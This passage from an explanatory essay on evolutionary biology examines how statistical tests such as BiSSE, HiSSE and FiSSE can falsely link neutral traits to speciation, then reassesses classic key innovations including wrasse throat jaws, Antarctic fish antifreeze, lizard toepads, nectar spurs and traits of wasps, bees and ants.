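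Rabosky and Goldberg then assigned states to the living whale species at random, without simulating any evolution. All 1,000 random assignments produced a significant result. Even labelling one species "1" and the other 86 "0" produced a significant result, whichever species they chose. On the uniform trees, labelling a single species produced a significant result in only 3 of 200 attempts.

### Other vertebrates and the length of their names

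To check whether the whale tree was unusual, Rabosky and Goldberg took 186 smaller trees, each with 200 to 500 species, from large published trees of birds, ray-finned fishes, amphibians, and lizards and snakes. They simulated ten neutral traits on each tree at each of the four rates, which gave 7,440 data sets. The trait was significantly associated with speciation in 61.5% of them.

They also tested a real but absurd trait, the number of letters in a species' Latin name. *Homo sapiens* has 11 and *Pan troglodytes*, the chimpanzee, has 14. Species in the same genus share the first word of their names, so close relatives tend to have names of similar length, as they would with an inherited trait. Rabosky and Goldberg classed each name as short or long compared with the median for its tree. Name length had a significant association with speciation in more than 69% of the trees in each of the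 four groups. Among fishes, the association was significant in 60 of 61 trees.

Some clades belong to more than one of the 186 trees, so the trees are not independent tests and the percentages are approximate. By then, biologists had used BiSSE and related methods in hundreds of studies. Rabosky and Goldberg did not re-examine those studies, so their results do not show how many reached a wrong conclusion. But the results clearly show that a significant result from one tree is weak evidence.

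### How one change in rate misleads the test

Unlike the uniform trees, real trees have some branches that split faster than others. There is strong evidence that whale diversification sped up somewhere on the lineage leading to most dolphins. BiSSE assumes either that every lineage has the same rates or that the rates depend on the trait being tested. It cannot represent dolphins speeding up for some other reason, so letting the rates depend on any trait that happens to be more common in dolphins than in other whales improves the fit.

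A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Leave out extinction, and suppose that the history of the trait is known. If *n* splits occur along branches with a total length of *T* million years, the best estimate of the speciation rate is *n*/*T*, and the log likelihood at that rate is *n* ln(*n*/*T*) − *n*. Now suppose that a fast clade has 40 splits along 200 million years of branches, and the rest of the tree has 40 splits along 400 million years. The test statistic, twice the gain in log likelihood from allowing two rates instead of one, depends on where the neutral trait occurs:

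| Branches that have the neutral trait | Test statistic (significant above 3.84) |
|---|---|
| All of the fast clade, none of the rest | 9.4 |
| Three-quarters of the fast clade, a quarter of the rest | 2.3 |
| The same shares, on a tree twice as large | 4.5 |
| Half of the fast clade, half of the rest | 0 |

In the first row, the trait and the speciation rate each changed once, and that coincidence is enough for a highly significant result. The trait doesn't have to match the fast clade exactly. More data makes the problem worse, because in a large enough tree even a slight difference in how common the trait is inside and outside the fast clade will become significant.

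Rabosky and Goldberg confirmed the mechanism in simulated trees of 200 species. One trait doubled the speciation rate, but they gave the test data only on a different, neutral trait. When the neutral trait evolved slowly, the test wrongly linked it to speciation in 18% to 45% of cases. False positives were much rarer when the neutral trait evolved quickly and the speciation rate changed often, because the two then had many chances to change independently.

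They also found that the test could detect a real effect more often when the trait had rarely changed, which most biologists would consider weaker evidence. In one set of simulations, a trait raised the speciation rate from 0.75 to 1. The test detected the effect in 77% of trees where the trait had rarely changed, but in only 42% of those where it had changed often. The result depends on how much of the tree has both the trait and the higher rate, not on how many separate times they arose together.

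### Counting one event many times

Statisticians would call this pseudoreplication, which means counting related cases that inherited one event as if they were independent. Wayne Maddison, who helped devise BiSSE, and Richard FitzJohn drew attention to the problem in a 2015 paper. They mainly discussed tests of whether two traits evolve together. Boyko and Beaulieu's *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters* explains that Maddison and FitzJohn showed that the most widely used of these tests almost always indicates a strong correlation when single events deep in the past could account for the pattern.

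Thousands of living mammal species have both fur and a distinctive set of middle ear bones, and other vertebrates have neither. Mammals inherited this combination from a common ancestor, so the coincidence happened only once, and a test that treats it as overwhelming evidence that fur and ear bones are connected is mistaken. Comparisons of sister clades avoid this mistake because they count each pair of clades as one observation, however many species it contains.

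Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018) argue in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods* that single events can mislead not only tests of diversification but nearly every method of finding associations between traits across species. They simulated two measurements that evolved independently in a pair of clades, then made both jump by unrelated random amounts on the branch leading to one clade. A standard method of correcting for shared ancestry still reported a relationship between the measurements too often, and larger jumps made this more likely. Uyeda and colleagues recommend adding a rival model in which one-off events on that branch explain both differences. A biologist can then check whether the two measurements are still related within each clade.

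### What pseudoreplication does not explain

Pseudoreplication is not the whole problem, because the tests also fail on traits that change very often, whose states end up scattered all over the tree. These traits produced fairly few false positives on Rabosky and Goldberg's simulated trees, but they produced the most on real trees. Across the 186 vertebrate trees, 74% of the fastest-changing traits were significant at the 0.001 level, compared with between 20% and 32% at each of the three slower rates. In the whale results, twenty of the fast-changing traits were nearly as common in dolphins as in other whales, and all twenty were significant, which the dolphins' faster speciation could not explain in the way described above.

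Rabosky and Goldberg suspect that BiSSE is too flexible when a trait changes constantly, because the living species then reveal almost nothing about their ancestors' states. The calculation covers every possible history, so it can improve the fit by placing state 1 on the parts of the tree that split quickly and state 0 on the parts that split slowly, almost regardless of which living species have which state. They add that speciation seems to have slowed over time among dolphins, which BiSSE also cannot represent, but they say they do not have a complete explanation.

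Checking a tree for rate changes beforehand also gives limited protection. Rabosky and Goldberg selected the bird trees in which a separate method had found little sign of rate changes. Between a quarter and just over half of the neutral traits on those trees still passed the test, depending on how fast the traits evolved.

### Whether these count as errors

In LibreTexts' *Potential Pitfalls and How to Avoid Them*, the biologist Luke Harmon objects to Rabosky and Goldberg calling their false positives Type I errors. A Type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. The null hypothesis here is that all lineages have the same constant rates. Harmon points out that this is false for real trees, so rejecting it is correct. The model with two rates is also wrong, but it usually fits better because it can capture some of the real variation.

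Jeremy Beaulieu and Brian O'Meara, who developed HiSSE, make the same objection in *Type I errors, Model rejection, & HiSSE vs. FiSSE* with the story of the boy who cried wolf. Suppose the sheep are dying in a snowstorm and the boy can shout only "wolf" or "no wolf". Shouting "no wolf" would suggest that nothing is wrong, while "wolf" would correctly report that sheep are dying but give the wrong cause.

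The objection to the terminology is correct, and it is useful because it shows that the fault lies in the choice of null hypothesis rather than in the arithmetic. But it doesn't justify the tests' conclusions. A biologist runs the test to learn whether a trait affects speciation, and one who concluded that long Latin names speed it up would be wrong whatever statisticians called the mistake. If anything, the objection makes the old results look weaker. Few biologists believe that a large group has had the same rates in every lineage throughout its history, so rejecting that idea tells them very little.

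### Adding a hidden factor

The obvious repair is to allow for causes other than the visible trait. HiSSE does this by giving each lineage a hidden state, A or B, as well as its visible state, 0 or 1. Each of the four combinations, 0A, 1A, 0B and 1B, has its own speciation and extinction rates. The hidden state stands for whatever else might change the rates, such as another trait, a climate or an absence of competitors. Because nobody observes the hidden state in any species, the calculation includes every possible history of it, as BiSSE already does for the unknown states of ancestors.

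More important for testing are the new null models that Beaulieu and O'Meara published with HiSSE in 2016. In these character-independent models, rates vary across the tree but depend only on the hidden state. In the version called CID-2, for example, 0A and 1A have the same rates, and so do 0B and 1B. Each null model allows as many different rates as the model it competes with:

| Model | What the rates depend on | Speciation rates | Extinction rates |
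|---|---|---|---|
| Old null model | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| BiSSE | The trait | 2 | 2 |
| CID-2 | A hidden factor | 2 | 2 |
| HiSSE | The trait and a hidden factor | 4 | 4 |
| CID-4 | A hidden factor | 4 | 4 |

To be favored, a trait-dependent model must now explain the variation in rates better than an unnamed factor would, rather than just allow the rates to vary.

Beaulieu and O'Meara tried this on what they called their worst case, simulated trees whose speciation rates varied for reasons unrelated to the trait. When the only alternative was the old null model, BiSSE received substantial support in nearly 80% of data sets. This fell to 1% once they added CID-2. When they also included HiSSE and CID-4, one of the two trait-dependent models received substantial support in about 16% of data sets. That is still three times the usual 5%, but the estimated rates for the trait's two states were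 then almost the same, so a careful reader would have concluded little about the trait's effect.

HiSSE can also produce false positives if it isn't compared with an equally flexible null model. In 2017, Rabosky and Goldberg compared BiSSE, CID-2 and HiSSE in 34 situations in which the trait had no effect, and the false positive rate exceeded 25% in nine of them. Beaulieu and O'Meara repeated the analysis with improved software and got slightly worse results, with rates above 25% in 13 situations. When they added CID-4, the rate fell in almost every situation. In one, with a fast-changing trait on a tree whose growth had slowed as species accumulated, it fell from 84% to 8%. Adding CID-4 did not make the models worse at detecting traits that did affect diversification.

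Three of the 34 situations remained a problem, and all three used the same large tree of corals. Beaulieu and O'Meara could find nothing about the trees or traits that predicted which cases would fail. In one of the coral cases, 54% of data sets still favoured a trait-dependent model. Beaulieu and O'Meara argue that biologists should look at the size of an effect and not just at which model fits best. The median ratio between the speciation rates of the two states in that case was 1.00, which correctly indicates no effect. But the estimated ratios were off by more than 10% in 30% of the data sets, so looking at effect sizes reduces the risk of finding an effect that is not there but does not remove it.

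### Comparing a real trait with invented ones

Another approach keeps the real tree and tests whether the real trait is more strongly associated with fast speciation than simulated traits are. Rabosky and Goldberg (2017) developed one such test, FiSSE. It first estimates a speciation rate for each living species from the lengths of the branches that lead to it, since short branches indicate frequent splitting. It then takes the difference between the average rates of species with and without the trait, and compares that difference with those for many neutral traits simulated on the same tree. If speciation has sped up in dolphins, the simulated traits coincide with that speedup as often as a real neutral trait would, so such a coincidence no longer looks unusual.

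FiSSE does not specify how speciation and extinction produced the tree, so it makes fewer assumptions that could be wrong. Rabosky and Goldberg tested it in situations that cause trouble for methods like BiSSE and found that it produced false positives at lower rates. But it needs trees of several hundred species and is poor at detecting effects on extinction. Beaulieu and O'Meara found it less likely than their own set of models to detect real effects on speciation.

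Biologists can also test the same trait in many clades. If an association is an accident of one tree's shape, the trait should seem to speed up speciation in some clades and slow it down in others. Rabosky and Goldberg's 2015 paper cites a study of 63 plant genera, which found that species with extra sets of chromosomes consistently diversified more slowly than their relatives, a pattern unlikely to arise by accident. This method needs a lot of data, but it restores the independent repetition that comparisons of sister clades always required.

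### A trait that arose once

None of these repairs can help much when a trait arose only once, because anything else that changed on the same branch would be found in exactly the same lineages. HiSSE can allow for some changes elsewhere on the tree, but the course text *SSE methods* points out that a single change can still produce substantial support for the idea that the trait drove diversification.

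More species would not help, because they would all have inherited the same event. *A robust semi-parametric test for detecting trait-dependent diversification* handles the problem with a test that detects an effect only when there are repeated associations. This requirement is reasonable, but it means that the test will not detect the effect of a unique trait, such as human-level intelligence, even if the trait really was the cause.

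### Whether fossils help

BiSSE and HiSSE usually use data from living species alone, but adding fossils may do little to expose false associations. Using 6,400 simulated data sets, do Rosario Petrucci and colleagues found that when the analysis left out the trait that really affected speciation, BiSSE often indicated with near certainty that a neutral trait affected it, whether or not fossils were included.

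Fossils improved the estimates of extinction rates, but the more fossils there were, the more often BiSSE linked differences in extinction to traits that had no effect on it. This is probably because fossils provide better evidence that extinction rates differed between lineages, but the model still has only one trait to explain the difference. The team used only BiSSE and treated each tree as known without error. They expect HiSSE to be less vulnerable to this problem, and they suggest running both BiSSE and HiSSE.

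A trait that lineages gain easily can end up as common as one that makes them diversify faster, so biologists can't tell the two apart from frequency alone. *On the mapping between evolutionary scenarios and governing rules* (Soewongsono and Landis, 2026) generalises this by deriving which combinations of rates lead to which long-run frequencies, and confirms that several different scenarios can lead to identical ones. It also reports that analyses of simulated trees of living species favour some of these scenarios over others. To some extent, analyses of real lizards and snakes and published BiSSE studies of flowering plants favour the same ones. If part of the agreement between published studies comes from the method, that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

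### Many histories for one tree

The problems so far come from models that are too simple, but there is also a deeper one. *Extant timetrees are consistent with a myriad of diversification histories* (Louca and Pennell, 2020) considers models in which speciation and extinction rates change over time but are the same for all lineages alive at any given moment. It proves that for any such history of rates, infinitely many others are exactly as likely to produce any given tree of living species. Even an infinitely large tree would not provide enough information to distinguish them.

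The proof rests on a quantity called the pulled speciation rate, λₚ:

λₚ(*t*) = λ(*t*) × *P*(*t*)

Here λ(*t*) is the speciation rate *t* million years ago, and *P*(*t*) is the probability that a lineage alive then has at least one descendant in the tree today. A tree of living species shows only lineages that left descendants, so it contains information about λₚ but not about λ and *P* separately. For any history of extinction, some history of speciation gives the same λₚ.

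Take a group whose speciation rate has always been 0.2 per million years and whose extinction rate has always been 0.1. Its tree looks exactly like that of a group in which nothing ever died out and speciation gradually doubled:

| Million years ago | First history: speciation | First history: extinction | Second history: speciation | Second history: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0 |
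| 20 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.107 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.123 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.144 | 0 |
| Today | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.200 | 0 |

If a new trait had spread through the group ten million years ago, someone who assumed the second history might credit the trait with a large rise in speciation, even though the first history has no such rise. Louca and Pennell give a real example with a tree of 79,874 seed plants. They fitted one history to the tree, then constructed another, equally likely, in which the rates followed the opposite trend.

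Rannala and Yang (2025) review several replies from biologists in *Reading tree leaves*. Legried and Terhorst proved that the ambiguity disappears if the tree has enough species and rates stay constant for long stretches, changing only a limited number of times. Kopperud and colleagues found that many of the alternative histories are impossible, for example because they involve negative extinction rates. Morlon and colleagues suggested using other biological knowledge to rule out implausible histories. *Diversification of flowering plants in space and time* adopts a similar defence, testing specific hypotheses and penalising complicated models. But Louca and Pennell had already argued that preferring simple models generally doesn't solve the problem, and it is hard to see why the true history should be the simplest one.

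Even when a unique answer exists in principle, the data may be too weak to find it. Rannala and Yang simulated a group that lost 75% of its species 66 million years ago and then formed new species five times as fast as before. The resulting tree had 21,801 living species. Even with the date and severity of the extinction supplied, they could not estimate the earlier speciation rate precisely or easily show that the rate had changed. Only four lineages from before the extinction had living descendants, so nearly all of the 21,801 species were no help in estimating the earlier rate.

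Louca and Pennell's proof does not cover state-dependent models, in which lineages alive at the same time can have different rates, so the shape of the tree provides extra information. Rannala and Yang report that some recent papers claim to have proved that such models have unique answers and others claim to have proved that they do not, so the matter is open. Fossils should help with the problem Louca and Pennell identified, and biologists can still estimate the present-day speciation rate if they know what share of living species the tree includes.

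### Clades that survived

The choice of what to study can also make biologists see causes that are not there. They often find that a group seems to have diversified quickly at first and then slowed down. *Potential survival of some, but not all, diversification methods* notes that a gradual fall in speciation could mean that the available niches had filled up. The early burst can lead people to look for a key innovation at the start.

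Budd and Mann (2018), in *History is written by the victors*, argue that this pattern can appear even when the underlying rates never change. Clades that have survived for a long time probably diversified quickly at first, because those that started slowly were more likely to die out. Budd and Mann call this the "push of the past". The later slowdown is then only a return to the average rate.

Suppose again that every lineage has a speciation rate of 0.2 and an extinction rate of 0.1, so clades grow at 0.1 per million years on average. A clade that begins as one lineage has a 50% chance of eventually dying out. The clades that survive cannot have lost their first lineage before it split, so their early growth depends only on how often they split. An early split raises a clade's chance of survival from 50% to 75%, since each of the two lineages has an even chance of leaving descendants. Early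 splits are therefore 1.5 times as frequent among the survivors, at 0.2 × 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 0.3 per million years. The survivors begin by growing three times as fast as the average clade, then slow towards 0.1 as they gain enough species that extinction becomes unlikely. Anyone who studied only the survivors would see a burst and a slow-down, even though every lineage had the same underlying speciation and extinction rates throughout.

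*SSE methods* illustrates the same kind of bias with the belief that dolphins rescue drowning sailors. Dolphins push interesting objects around. Sailors they push towards the shore say the dolphins saved them, but nobody can interview those they push out to sea.

Choosing clades for their size rather than just their survival should strengthen the effect, since a lucky start is one way a clade becomes large. The effect means that a fast start may not need a special cause. It doesn't show that any particular radiation was luck, because a real key innovation would also produce a fast start. University of Leeds' *Evolutionary history 'written by the victors?'* quotes Mann's advice to check for statistical biases before "creating elaborate theories to explain" the patterns that emerge from the data.

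A similar selection affects which traits get studied. In Rabosky and Goldberg's simulations, when a slowly evolving neutral trait produced a false positive, the newer state was usually the one that seemed to speed up speciation. They attribute this to their rule of keeping only traits in which both states were reasonably common. A new state that arises in a lineage that leaves few descendant species stays rare, and nobody studies it. If it happens to arise in a lineage about to diversify, hundreds of species inherit it, and it looks like the cause of the diversification.

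## Famous key innovations after closer testing

Biologists proposed most of the famous key innovations before they had large dated evolutionary trees or models such as BiSSE. Later tests have weakened some of these cases, strengthened others, and shown that a few of the traits mattered in a different way than biologists first thought.

### The second jaws of wrasses and parrotfishes

Ray-finned fishes have a second set of jaws in the throat, made of modified gill bones. The mouth catches food and the throat jaws process it. In wrasses, cichlids, damselfishes and a few other groups, the throat jaws are much stronger. The two lower bones have fused into one, which hangs from the skull in a sling of muscle, and the upper bones move against the skull on a joint. This arrangement evolved independently in seven groups. In 1973, the biologist Karel Liem argued that it let the two sets of jaws evolve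 separately, because a mouth that no longer had to crush food could specialise in catching it. He thought this explained why cichlids eat such varied food.

Biologists later credited the same jaws with the success of wrasses, a family of about 600 species that includes the parrotfishes. Alfaro, Brock and colleagues (2009), in *Does evolutionary innovation in pharyngeal jaws lead to rapid lineage diversification*, tested this with a dated tree of 131 species. Early on, wrasses gained species at a roughly constant rate. If the jaws had opened new ways of life, the rate should have started high and then fallen as those ways of life filled up. Over 40% of wrasse species other than parrotfishes trace back to a burst about 30 million years after the jaws evolved.

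Parrotfishes also have a grinding mill in the throat that can process algae and coral skeletons. A BiSSE analysis seemed to show that lineages with the mill formed species four times as fast as other wrasses (0.234 against 0.059 per million years). When Alfaro and colleagues left out two young genera, *Scarus* and *Chlorurus*, the rates became almost identical (0.053 and 0.057), because the whole effect had come from a single speedup long after the mill evolved.

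In those two genera, males and females differ strongly in colour and males defend harems, so the team suggested that competition for mates had driven the speedup. A BiSSE test of strong colour differences gave an even higher statistic, about 32. But the team counted only these two genera as having the trait, after another method had already identified them as unusually fast. Any trait confined to the two genera would have scored the same. Competition for mates is a plausible explanation, but this test is weak evidence for it.

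Liem's claim was about variety as well as the number of species. Roberts-Hugghis, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *A classic key innovation constrains oral jaw functional diversification in fishes*, filmed 689 feeding strikes by 228 species at 2,000 frames per second. Fishes without the modified throat jaws varied more, with 3.4 times the variance in head shape and 4.7 times the variance in how far the head moves during a strike. Part of this gap probably comes from the sample, because the 95 species without the modified jaws belong to 39 families, while the 133 with them belong to only four.

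The rates of evolution are better evidence. Head movement evolved 2.3 times as fast in fishes without the modified jaws, in a model that also let rates vary for other reasons. Head shape showed no such difference. The sample left out the cichlids of the African Great Lakes, which evolve unusually fast, so the true gap may be smaller. Roberts-Hugghis and colleagues also cite several studies that found the two sets of jaws evolve together, contrary to Liem's mechanism. They still call the jaws a functional innovation because lineages that have them start eating hard and tough foods exceptionally often.

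### What the jaws cost cichlids

About 500 species of cichlid evolved in Lake Victoria within 15,000 years. Their throat jaws are tens of millions of years older, so the jaws cannot explain the timing of the radiation, though they may partly explain how it ended.

In the 1950s, people introduced the Nile perch, a large predator without the modified jaws. About half the cichlid species later died out. The Swiss aquatic research institute Eawag reports in *Competitors can pose more of a threat than predators* (2015) that these included more than 80 of the roughly 100 species that ate larger fish. Many species that ate plants or crustaceans recovered.

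*A pharyngeal jaw evolutionary innovation facilitated extinction in Lake Victoria cichlids* (McGee, Borstein and colleagues, 2015) attributes the extinctions to competition with the Nile perch. The fused bones that let cichlids crush snails also narrow the throat. National Geographic reports that fish-eating cichlids had mouths about as large as the perch's but could open their throat jaws only half as wide. A Nile perch swallows a fish within minutes, while a cichlid of the same size needs many hours. Slow feeding had done cichlids little harm when every fish-eater in the lake was equally slow.

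The perch also ate cichlids, and nutrient pollution was changing the lake at the same time. *Severe Bottleneck Impacted the Genomic Structure of Egg-Eating Cichlids in Lake Victoria* attributes the heavy losses among fish-eaters to predation. But evidence from elsewhere supports the competition argument. Across marine fishes, McGee and colleagues found that the modified jaws make it harder for a lineage to live by eating other fish. In Lake Tanganyika, cichlids have long lived alongside competitors without such jaws and have never specialised in eating large fish.

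The same trait can therefore help a clade in one period and contribute to extinctions in another. A test that estimates a single diversification rate for the trait would average the two effects.

### Antifreeze in Antarctic fishes

Fish in icy seawater can freeze to death if ice crystals grow in their bodies. Notothenioids, the dominant fishes around Antarctica, have antifreeze proteins that stop this growth. Their Antarctic branch has 123 species and makes up over 90% of the fish biomass in the coldest waters. Three older branches of the group lack antifreeze, live almost entirely outside Antarctic waters, and have nine species in total.

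Matschiner, Hanel and Salzburger (2011), in *On the Origin and Trigger of the Notothenioid Adaptive Radiation*, reasoned that if antifreeze set off the radiation, the radiation should have begun when the sea was freezing. They concluded that the dates fit, because their tree, dated with fossils, put the start at 23.9 million years ago, in the middle of a cold period from 24.1 to 23.7 million years ago.

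The match in timing between the radiation and Antarctic cooling is weaker than it looks. The 95% interval for the start of the radiation runs from 31.9 to 16.7 million years ago, and Antarctica cooled in several steps. Large ice sheets were shedding ice into the sea by 34 million years ago and may have become permanent only about 14 million years ago. An interval this wide would almost certainly overlap with at least one cooling event.

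Much of the diversity also came later. In the same tree, four of the five Antarctic families began to diversify only about 14.7 million years ago. In *Ancient climate change, antifreeze, and the evolutionary diversification of Antarctic fishes* (2012), Near, Dornburg and colleagues found that the lineages with the most species diversified at least 10 million years after antifreeze evolved, during a later period of cooling. They concluded that antifreeze was not the only trigger.

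Other fishes provide a comparison, because antifreeze evolved several times:

- Arctic cod and some of their relatives have almost identical proteins, but their subfamily has only 23 species.
- Graham, Gauthier and Davies (2022), in *Origin of an antifreeze protein gene in response to Cenozoic climate change*, report that another type evolved independently in four branches of fishes. According to Matschiner and colleagues, the groups they knew to have this type had not radiated much.
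- Eelpouts have over 200 species and a third type of antifreeze, which Hobbs, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Antifreeze protein dispersion in eelpouts and related fishes*, date to about 18 million years ago. But by 2011 researchers had found it in comparatively few eelpouts, so its part in their success was unclear.

Antarctica offered fish with antifreeze a habitat with few competitors, which the Arctic did not. *The genomic basis for colonizing the freezing Southern Ocean* describes a rich earlier fish fauna that died out around Antarctica as the sea froze, while antifreeze let notothenioids survive. Antifreeze is therefore a good example of a key innovation in the ecological sense, but evidently it does not produce many species by itself.

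### Sticky toes

Geckos, anoles and some skinks have toepads that cling to bark and leaves. Gamble, Greenbaum and colleagues (2012) explain in *Repeated Origin and Loss of Adhesive Toepads in Geckos* that a gecko's grip comes from van der Waals forces, the weak attraction between molecules that are very close together, with some help from friction.

Miller and Stroud, in *Novel tests of the key innovation hypothesis* (2022), tested whether toepads affect how often lizard lineages move into and out of trees, rather than whether lizards with toepads have more species. Using an evolutionary tree of 2,692 lizard species, they estimated that toepads evolved several times, in three major clades, and that living in trees evolved more than 100 times. Toepads tend to evolve in lineages that already live in trees, and those lineages rarely lose their pads while they stay there. Tree-dwelling lineages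 without pads leave the trees more often than those with pads, and ground-dwelling lineages with pads readily move into trees.

Most lizard lineages that moved into trees did so without toe pads, so pads are not required for living there, but they seem to make it easier for a lineage to stay. This is strong evidence that pads are a "key innovation" in the ecological sense, because the mechanism is known and pads evolved more than once in lizards. The evidence is weaker than 2,692 species might suggest, though, because most lizards with pads inherited them from a few ancestors.

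The evidence that toepads increase the number of species is weaker. Matschiner and colleagues mention that anoles and geckos both have toepads and many species, but two cases are too few for a comparison of sister clades to reach statistical significance.

### Nectar spurs

The nectar spurs of columbines are more directly connected to speciation, because the length of these hollow tubes affects which animals can drink the nectar. In 1995, the biologists Scott Hodges and Michael Arnold argued that spurs had helped columbines diversify. Later studies linked spurs, or differences in their length, to faster diversification in other plants. According to *Floral KNOX Expression Supports Parallel Evolution of Nectar Spurs in Snapdragon Relatives*, spurs occur in 23 families of flowering plants and have evolved many times.

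Darwin suggested that long spurs evolved through a race between an orchid and a long-tongued moth, each evolving greater length in response to the other. The alternative is that spurs lengthen quickly when a plant switches to a new pollinator with a longer tongue. *How do you build a nectar spur?* reports that switches explain most changes in spur length better than races do, both in columbines and among the relatives of snapdragons. This matters for the claim that spurs are a key innovation, because a switch in part of a species' range can stop two populations from interbreeding, while a race can lengthen the spurs of a single species without dividing it.

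The mechanism does not work everywhere. *Impatiens*, a large genus with spurs, has generalised pollination, according to *The cellular and molecular basis of the spur development in Impatiens uliginosa*. If spurs helped *Impatiens* to diversify, they must have done so in some other way.

Building a spur may not take a large genetic change. *Comparative transcriptomics of early petal development across four diverse species of Aquilegia* found only 35 candidate genes consistently associated with spur tissue in columbines, and identified prolonged cell division as a key process. The number of mutations involved could be higher or lower than 35, because a single mutation can alter the activity of many genes and one gene can accumulate many mutations.

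### Four traits of wasps, bees and ants

*Key innovations and the diversification of Hymenoptera* tested four proposed innovations on one evolutionary tree, using 30 models, including HiSSE and null models with hidden factors. Hymenoptera, the order of wasps, bees, ants and sawflies, has more than 150,000 described species. About 70% are parasitoids, whose larvae each feed on a single host as they develop. The earliest Hymenoptera ate plants, and some descendants of parasitoids, such as bees and gall wasps, returned to eating plants.

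The researchers repeated each test on two versions of the tree because the positions of some groups are uncertain. The table shows the best model's lead over the next best in AICc, a score that rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters. A lead below 2 means little, and one above 10 is usually considered strong.

| Trait | Origin (million years ago) | Rates in the best model depend on | Lead in each version | Verdict |
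|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasp waist | Once, about 226 | The trait and a hidden factor | 8.6 and 0.9 | Unclear |
| Stinger | Once, about 142 | A hidden factor only | 32.3 and 44.1 | Not supported |
| Parasitoid life | Once, about 234 | The trait and a hidden factor | 6.6 and 2.7 | Unclear |
| Return to plant food | Several times, from about 105 | The trait and a hidden factor | 15.4 and 39.3 | Supported |

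The wasp waist shows why the best model is not enough to show that a trait sped up diversification. In that model, the waist combined with one hidden state appeared to increase diversification more than a hundredfold. But other methods found no clear speedup where the waist first evolved. The model's result may reflect only the fact that every later speedup happened in a lineage with a waist.

The return to plant food has better support because several methods give the same result. Bees, excluding one early-branching family, diversify at about 0.154 per million years, nearly three times the background rate of 0.055. But some groups that returned to plants, such as pollen wasps, have few species.

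Eating plants cannot be the whole explanation, since sawflies and their relatives have always eaten plants and have only 7,882 species, against 144,809 for the narrow-waisted wasps, bees and ants. The researchers suggest that the parasitoid past of the narrow-waisted group made the difference. Parasitoids lay their eggs on or in the food their young will need, and bees and gall wasps may have kept this habit and applied it to pollen and plant tissue. This is a hypothesis that the researchers' models did not test directly.

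Of the four traits, only the supported one evolved repeatedly. The researchers acknowledge that key innovations are particularly hard to confirm, both statistically and conceptually, when a trait arose only once or early in a group's history. Their doubts about the waist and parasitoid life may therefore stem as much from the limits of the tests as from the biology.

### Why the effects often come late

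A long delay between a trait's origin and a radiation could mean that the trait had no effect, or that it needed something else first. Parasitoid wasps may have had to wait for hosts. Their way of life is about 230 million years old, but the insects that most of them now attack diversified mainly in the last 150 million years. *Diversification in evolutionary arenas* argues that a radiation generally starts when a new trait appears that suits an existing environment, or a new environment appears that suits an existing trait.

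Allowing a delay between a trait and the burst of diversification it supposedly caused is reasonable, but it makes key innovation claims harder to refute. All wrasses have the modified jaws, so every burst within the family came after the jaws evolved. If any delay is acceptable, no date for a burst could be evidence that the jaws didn't cause it. The claim becomes testable again if someone can identify what else the trait needed to cause a burst and date that independently. Biologists can do this for Antarctic fishes, because sediments record when the ocean cooled, and to some extent for parasitoids, because their hosts have their own dated evolutionary trees. For the main burst in wrasses, nobody seems to have identified what was needed besides the jaws.

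### Innovations made of several traits

An innovation's effect can also depend on another trait. The biologists Michael Donoghue and Michael Sanderson coined "synnovation" for a combination of new traits that interact.

The parts of bird flight arose millions of years apart. Ernst Mayr called bird flight a key innovation in 1963, and in 1990 Joel Cracraft objected that such labels can present a long process as one event. Some dinosaurs that could not fly already had feathers. *Archaeopteryx*, which lived about 150 million years ago, had feathered wings, but nobody has found a bony breastbone in its skeletons. Birds with a large, keeled breastbone, which anchors powerful flight muscles, appear in rocks roughly 20 million years younger. The origin of flight therefore has no single date, and a test that used one would have to choose among these changes.

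According to *Key innovations and the diversification of Hymenoptera*, insects likewise diversified rapidly only after some of them evolved the ability to flex their wings, long after wings first appeared.

Tests of single traits can mislead when an effect depends on a combination, because the trait that completes the combination tends to appear responsible for the whole effect. Suppose that lineages with trait A diversify at the ordinary rate of 0.1 per million years, or at 0.3 if they also have trait B. If one in ten lineages with A also has B, the average rate for A is 0.12, and a test could easily miss the difference. A test of B would show that it triples the rate, even if B would do nothing without A.

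The fish jaws may be part of such a combination. Burress, Tan and Wainwright (2019) suggest that an innovation's effect can depend on a lineage's other traits. *Surfperches versus Damselfishes* compares two groups that both have the modified throat jaws. Surfperches evolved new head shapes faster and in more directions, probably because they can change their bite strength without changing how far their jaws extend. Bite strength and jaw extension are more closely tied in damselfishes.

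### Which cases hold up

Most of these traits are well supported as key innovations under the ecological definition. Throat jaws gave fishes access to hard foods, antifreeze allowed life in freezing water, and toepads help lizards stay in trees. Under the diversification definition, nectar spurs and the return to plant food have the best support, though neither increased diversification in every group. The case that throat jaws increased the number of species is now much weaker, and antifreeze seems to have had that effect only after the ocean had emptied of competitors.

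In the stronger cases, the trait evolved repeatedly, as the tests require, and biologists can observe what it does in living species, for example by measuring grip or watching pollinators. A large difference between two clades is much less convincing. Nigro, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Key Adaptive Trait Promotes Contrasting Modes of Diversification in a Bivalve Clade*, compare clams with siphons, the tubes that let them breathe while buried, to clams without them. A family with siphons has 745 species after about 170 million years, while a clade without them has 397 after about 420 million. The average diversification rate is about 2.7 times as high with siphons. But the researchers chose the family with the most species from a much larger group with siphons, which accounts for some of the difference.

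## What can be inferred when general intelligence arose only once

*Key innovations and the diversification of Hymenoptera* tested whether four traits increased diversification, and the only one with clear support had evolved several times. Human-level intelligence evolved only once, and its success can't be measured by counting living species.

### A different measure of success

Biologists count species when they study beetles or whales, but to ask the same question about humans we have to measure something like ecological and technological dominance instead. There are about eight billion humans and probably fewer than 400,000 chimpanzees and bonobos, a ratio of more than 20,000 to one, and of these three species only humans farm or smelt metal.

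Biologists can calculate how often chance alone would produce a lopsided split in numbers of species. Nobody has a similar model for dominance, so nobody can say how surprising a ratio of 20,000 to one is. The choice of dominance as the measure also comes from looking at what humans are good at, and Antarctic krill do far better by number of individuals. Finally, the human branch has only one surviving species, so a model like BiSSE has no splits among living species to time.

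### What one comparison can show

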